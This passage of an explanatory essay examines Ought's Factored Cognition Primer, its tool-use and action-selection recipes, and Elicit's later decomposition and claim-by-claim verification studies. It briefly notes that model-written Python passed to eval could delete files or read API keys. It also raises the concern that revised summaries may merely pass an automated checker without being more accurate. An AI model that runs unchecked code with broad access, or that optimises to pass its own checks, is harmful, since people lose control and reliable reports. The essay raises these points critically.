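The tool-use chapter adds information that the model doesn't have. When the program asks who the president of the United States is, GPT-3 answers Donald Trump, although Joe Biden had been in office for 20 months when the Primer came out. The search recipe sends the question to Google and puts the titles, links and short excerpts of the results into the prompt. The model then answers Joe Biden. (Since January 2025 the first answer has been correct again and the second out of date, which makes the case for searching rather well.)

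In a second version, the model writes its own search query. The sample question asks how many people went to the beach in San Francisco on September 12, 2022, judging by the weather. The model sensibly searches for the beach weather that day, but then answers that the beaches will be busy, without giving a number. The recipe reads only the excerpts on the results page, and the Primer leaves opening the pages themselves as an exercise. A search like this might have exposed Alice's mistake about Portugal, but the Primer never gives its debaters tools.

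For arithmetic, the chapter uses Python. GPT-3 alone multiplies 578,921 by 12,312 and gets 7,223,849,252, but the correct product is 7,127,675,352. A reader could easily accept the model's figure because it is only 1.3% too high and its last two digits are right. In the new recipe, the model writes the expression `578921 * 12312`, Python evaluates it, and the recipe adds the result to the prompt for the final answer, which is then correct. The difference is larger for compound interest on $500 at 3.7% for 16 years, where the model answers $1,034,957.29 alone and $894.19 with Python.

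Python does the arithmetic correctly, but the model can still give it the wrong expression. In the cookie problem, Python would have calculated 192/16 and returned the same wrong answer, 12 cookies per person.

Stuhlmüller and colleagues also warn that "evaluating arbitrary expressions is dangerous" and that nobody should use this approach outside highly experimental code. The recipe passes the model's text straight to Python's `eval` function, which runs it with the same access to the computer as the recipe. An expression could delete a file or read the OpenAI key that ICE stores on the reader's machine. The recipe doesn't restrict what the model may write, and nobody has to approve an expression before it runs.

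### One choice, and the loop Ought didn't write

In the action-selection chapter, the program uses the model to choose among these methods. The prompt describes three options (web search, computation and reasoning) and ends just before the number of the chosen option. A `classify` call returns the probability of each number, and the program runs the recipe with the highest probability. For "How many people live in Germany?", web search gets 0.99. For "What are the effects of climate change?", web search gets 0.77 and reasoning gets 0.22.

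Stuhlmüller and colleagues remark that the climate question might need clarification, but the program has no way to request it and runs the search just as it would at 0.99. The code also lets the model choose among five numbers when there are only three options, so it would crash if 4 or 5 ranked highest. This doesn't happen in the printed examples.

Many questions need more than one action. The Primer's example asks for the base-10 logarithms of the US and Chinese populations. Answering it well means looking up the two populations and then computing the logarithms, about 8.5 and 9.1. A program that chooses only one action has to leave either the facts or the calculation to GPT-3. The chapter on choosing actions repeatedly was meant to address this, but it contains only the example, a note that "this chapter hasn't been written yet", and an exercise with links to a sample trace and some code.

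The final chapter, on generalized amplification, is also just an exercise. At each point the model could answer, ask a subquestion, check an answer, search the web, run Python or write out its reasoning, and each result could inform the next choice. The hint calls this a fairly small change to the previous chapter's repeated action selection, which Ought didn't write.

Others were already building such loops. Reppert and colleagues list WebGPT (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by using a text-based web browser, and ReAct (October 2022), which alternated written reasoning with actions such as searches. By 2026 this kind of loop was the normal way to build an AI agent. The model reads a task, writes an action, receives the result and continues until its output indicates that the task is done.

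These agents differ from the Primer's design in two ways that affect supervision. The Primer's model picks from a short menu, and the reader can see the probability of every option. A 2026 agent usually writes its own commands, so there is no complete list of what it might do next. It also keeps a growing record of its work in its prompt, whereas the prompt for each call in a recipe contains only what the program puts there. The record lets later actions build on earlier ones, as the logarithm question requires. But the steps are then no longer mostly independent, so someone checking one step may have to read everything before it.

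Some agents pass subtasks to other agents and read their reports, which is closer to amplification but brings back the problem of unchecked subanswers. Jia and Mu list these reports and tool outputs among the ways a wrong step that a model did not write can enter its reasoning. They imitated this by planting errors, but tested only small models working alone.

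## How the Primer was used, and what Elicit did with the method

On the Primer's last page, Stuhlmüller and colleagues point readers to the work Ought left undone and suggest joining a Slack group, submitting changes to the code of ICE or the Primer, or applying for a job at Ought. They also offered a "quick take" on readers' solutions to the exercises. Ought (2022) said in its release announcement that it wanted outside collaborators because it thought research on factored cognition "parallelizes unusually well".

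Ought also presented the material at an online "lab meeting" on 16 September 2022. It invited alignment researchers, engineers who could build debugging tools, and people outside machine learning who could help create datasets. The 73-minute recording includes demonstrations of amplification, Python arithmetic and a recipe about placebos, as well as a segment of under two minutes on getting started with ICE and the Primer.

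Other people also used the material. Class Central, an online course catalogue, lists a 2-hour-29-minute recording in which a presenter named Charles works through the Primer in code. Another developer built *CITOplasm*, a library on top of ICE with ready-made functions for asking, chaining, comparing and verifying.

The most concrete example of someone doing the exercises is a short program that Maggie Appleton, Ought's designer, posted on 30 December 2022. It combines two exercises from the chapter on short texts. In Appleton (2022), the model answers the question about Ought's hackathon in one call, then receives that answer in a second call with a request for a better one. One exercise is to begin the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", but Appleton put the phrase in the instructions above the question. She left out the chapter's third exercise, which repeats the improvement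 until the answer stops changing.

Her program shows that at least one staff member practised with the Primer, but not that Ought required new staff to take it. None of these uses came with a measurement of what people learned.

### Finding the step that fails

Ought's own use of ICE is much better documented. In January 2023 Reppert and colleagues described how they had improved Elicit's answers to questions about research papers, using a workflow they call *iterated decomposition*. A developer writes the simplest recipe that might work and runs it on papers for which the right answers are known. The developer then opens the traces of the wrong answers in ICE and looks for the step that failed. The developer may split that step further, give it more context or rewrite its prompt, then rerun the tests. This process repeats until the recipe is good enough or the time or money runs out.

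They started from the select-then-generate program that Elicit was using at the time. A small ranking model picked the paragraph most relevant to the question, and a version of GPT-3 answered from that paragraph alone. The Primer's recipe, by comparison, passes on three. On test papers that Ought had set aside, accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Test cases | Elicit's program | Best recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
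| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which treatment groups did each have? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group stick to its treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Elicit's program was wrong about whether there was a placebo in 14 of the 48 trials, each time missing one that had been used. In ten of these trials, the selected paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, the paragraph mentioned the placebo without describing it fully, and GPT-3 failed to conclude that there had been one.

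Ought's new recipe had two branches. The first worked as a careful reader would, listing the trial's arms (the groups that get different treatments), describing each one, deciding whether any looked like a placebo, and checking whether participants could have told which arm they were in. The second checked whether each paragraph showed that the trial used a placebo, then combined the answers.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the plain pass over every paragraph, and the careful branch contributed almost nothing. Whenever the careful branch found an arm that looked like a placebo, its last step also found that participants might have been able to tell, so it reported that the matter was unclear.

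Reppert and colleagues also wrote a simple keyword rule that uses no language model. It classifies a trial as having no placebo if the paper contains a word like "open-label". Otherwise, it classifies the trial as having a placebo only if the paper contains a word like "placebo". The rule was right for 45 of the 48 trials (94%), and the full recipe was right for 47.

The recipe did far better than the keyword rule on the harder question of what the placebo was. It was right for 13 of the 20 trials, while the keyword rule, which copied out the first sentence with a matching word, was right for 2. The recipe ranked paragraphs by comparing them in pairs, as one of the Primer's exercises suggests, and answered from the best of them. This is better evidence that splitting the task helps, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the recipe's accuracy runs from about 43% to 82%.

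### Where the rest of the gains came from

The papers reported adherence, meaning how well participants stuck to their treatment, for only 56 of the 135 arms. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would therefore have been right 59% of the time, more often than Elicit's program, which scored 53%. The best recipe scored 70%, a modest gain over that baseline.

The errors again came mainly from the selection step. In 51 cases, which made up 80% of its errors, Elicit's program reported that adherence wasn't mentioned when it was. In all 51, the selected paragraph didn't contain the answer. When Ought supplied the right passages and left the answering step unchanged, accuracy rose to 77%, which was higher than the best complete recipe achieved.

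Reppert and colleagues improved the selection step with an ingenious trick. They gave GPT-3 each paragraph with the question, but instead of collecting its answer, they measured how likely it was to write "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If x₁, …, x_t are the tokens (words or parts of words) in that sentence, the score is

exp((1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

which is the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. A low score suggests that the paragraph does contain an answer. The recipe keeps every paragraph that scores below a cutoff and passes them on in their original order. For adherence, this raised the share of relevant paragraphs that the program found from 9% to 76%.

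Better selection raised accuracy on adherence from 53% to 61%. Adding worked examples to the answering prompt, each with a question, a passage and an expert's answer, raised it to 70%. With these examples, the model also gave the average daily intake, where it might otherwise have written only that compliance was good. On the language-processing papers, selection raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and the examples raised it to 69%. About half of the improvement on each task therefore came from the examples, which are useful but have little to do with decomposition.

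Some additional steps lowered accuracy on some tasks. In one, the model reread the selected paragraphs together and discarded those that seemed unnecessary, which lowered accuracy on adherence from 61% to 54%. Another step addressed the objection from critics of factored cognition that a worker who sees only a fragment lacks context. It added explanations from earlier paragraphs in square brackets, so that each paragraph would make sense by itself. This raised accuracy at listing experiments from 55% to 65%, but lowered it on treatment groups from 78% to 75% and on adherence from 61% to 54%. Most passages about adherence were already clear enough, and the added text mainly led the model to make mistakes.

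These experiments support the workflow more strongly than they support factored cognition as a theory of reasoning. Ought found which step to fix by looking at traces, and the same fixes worked on papers from an unrelated field. But Reppert and colleagues say their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts. Models in 2026 can read a whole paper at once, so the same recipes would probably add less today. The developers also had the correct answers throughout, while Ought's safety argument was about tasks for which nobody has them.

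Reppert and colleagues expected that, without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance. They hoped models would take over the workflow by writing the decompositions, diagnosing errors and repairing the programs, while people could still follow how the models reached an answer.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

In its 2022 AMA, Ought described Elicit's architecture as "an implementation of factored cognition". Elicit then became a separate organisation. According to a summary of Ought's website on MapQuest, Ought spun it off as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, which had raised $9 million in venture funding. *Iterated Decomposition* came out under Ought's name in January 2023, and by October Stuhlmüller was publishing under Elicit's.

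The October paper is about hallucinations, which are claims in a model's summary that the source text doesn't support. They are a serious problem for a product like Elicit. *Factored Verification*, a post on Elicit's website, explains that users either waste time checking false claims or, worse, believe them.

One of the example questions in *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023), "What is the impact of creatine on cognition?", also appears in the Primer. GPT-3 answered it from memory in the Primer, but in *Factored Verification* the model receives the abstracts of eight papers that Elicit has found and must cite a paper for each claim, so the answer can be checked against the abstracts instead of a model's memory.

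The method is close to the Primer's step-by-step verifier. One call splits the summary into claims. A separate call for each claim gives the probability that the source supports it. The program multiplies these probabilities,

P(summary) = P(claim₁) · P(claim₂) · … · P(claimₙ),

and flags the summary if the product is too low. Unlike the product in the cookie problem, this one is valid only if the claims are independent, because each call judges a claim by itself. George and Stuhlmüller assume this for simplicity. It is unlikely to be exactly true, since a model that has misread an abstract may well make several false claims about it.

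George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with an accurate summary and one containing a subtle error. ChatGPT scored 61.2% when it reasoned step by step about the whole summary and 71.2% when it checked claims in separate calls. When they had it list and check all the claims in a single call, it scored 63.3%. The instructions were essentially the same, so most of the gain seems to come from using separate calls. This is probably the most direct evidence for decomposition in Elicit's published work.

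GPT-4 scored 75.5% with step-by-step reasoning and 76.2% with separate checks, and on 4,000 test items a difference that small could easily be chance. If stronger models can already split up the task internally, the reason to split it up outside the model has to be that people can inspect the steps.

George and Stuhlmüller then applied the method to summaries for 200 real Elicit searches. They checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts themselves and agreed with all of those that called a claim supported, but with only 66% of those that called a claim unsupported. They therefore multiplied the number of reported hallucinations by two thirds. The program also collected the critiques of the unsupported claims and prompted the model to revise its summary in response.

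| Model | Estimated hallucinations per summary, before revision | After revision | Summaries with a reported hallucination, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 | 54.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 83.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 | 87.0% | 81.5% |

Simply asking GPT-4 to find and correct the false claims in its own summaries raised the number of reported hallucinations from 1.55 to 2.13 per summary. Checking each sentence against the abstracts it cites therefore seems to matter.

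The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests, because the same kind of automated check both produced the critiques and counted the remaining errors. A revised summary may have fewer errors, or it may just be better at passing this check. Ought warned about this gap between seeming good and being good in its 2022 essay, and only people who compare the revised summaries with the sources can measure it.

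Such people are hard to find. George and Stuhlmüller thought they would have missed many of the errors without GPT-4's critique. One summary stated that British family doctors with their own budgets had secured shorter waiting times for patients, but the abstract said only that the study had investigated whether they did. When Elicit asked contractors without expert knowledge to judge such claims, they agreed with each other on unsupported claims only 38% of the time.

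### What Elicit asks of its engineers

By 2024 Elicit was looking for experience with factored cognition in job applicants. In *How To Hire AI Engineers*, published that year, Brady and Wiggins write that applicants should have done a serious project with language models, "ideally with some level of factored cognition". They explain factored cognition as breaking a problem into chunks and deciding which to give to a model and which to handle with ordinary code. The Primer's exercises are good practice for this.

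For most of the technical interview, however, applicants changed a small web application, for example by making it cancel a request when the user closes the browser tab. Brady, who ran Elicit's engineering team, explained that calls to language models are slow and often fail. Their response times could vary tenfold within an hour. Readers of the Primer write plenty of asynchronous code, but its recipes don't handle model calls that fail or take far too long.

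Brady and Wiggins also recommend the *Machine Learning Reading List* that Elicit maintains for new employees. The list has tiers, and readers are supposed to finish the first tier in every subject before starting the second. Under task decomposition, the first tier has Ought's essay on supervising process and the 2018 paper on amplification. The third tier has *Iterated Decomposition* and *Factored Verification*. The Primer is in the lowest tier, "4+", along with Ought's experiment on film reviews. An employee who follows the recommended order would learn the theory long before writing a recipe, and might stop before reaching the Primer.

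Elicit marks everything it has added since 26 November 2025. Three of these additions are under debate and three under tool use, but none are under task decomposition. One of the new papers is about GEPA, a method in which a model reads records of a program's runs and rewrites the prompts that caused problems. This is close to the automated workflow Reppert and colleagues had hoped for, though Elicit lists it under tool use rather than task decomposition.

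### Running the exercises today

ICE was still being updated after Elicit's departure, but it never became a finished product. As of May 2025, Ought's published code had last been changed on 7 April 2025, two and a half years after the release. It had 22 open issues and still carried a warning that the interface "may change at any point". The Primer's setup page, *Before We Start*, still has the original instructions, which require Python 3.9, 3.10 or 3.11 and a key for OpenAI's models.

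OpenAI has retired the GPT-3 models behind the printed examples, so nobody can reproduce those outputs exactly. The Primer's recipes call ICE's default model. If that model has been retired, the calls will fail until the reader chooses another one in the settings. This doesn't affect human mode, which doesn't use a model.

Some of the Primer's recipes may not work as intended even with a newer model. The `classify` method needs the probability of each possible reply, which some models don't provide. George and Stuhlmüller ran into this with ChatGPT in 2023 and had to count each "Yes" as 1 and each "No" as 0. With scores like these, the Primer's paper-reading recipe couldn't rank paragraphs properly, because all those marked "Yes" would tie for first. Readers who get a current model running will also need harder questions than the Primer's, since such a model can solve the cookie problem in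 a single call.
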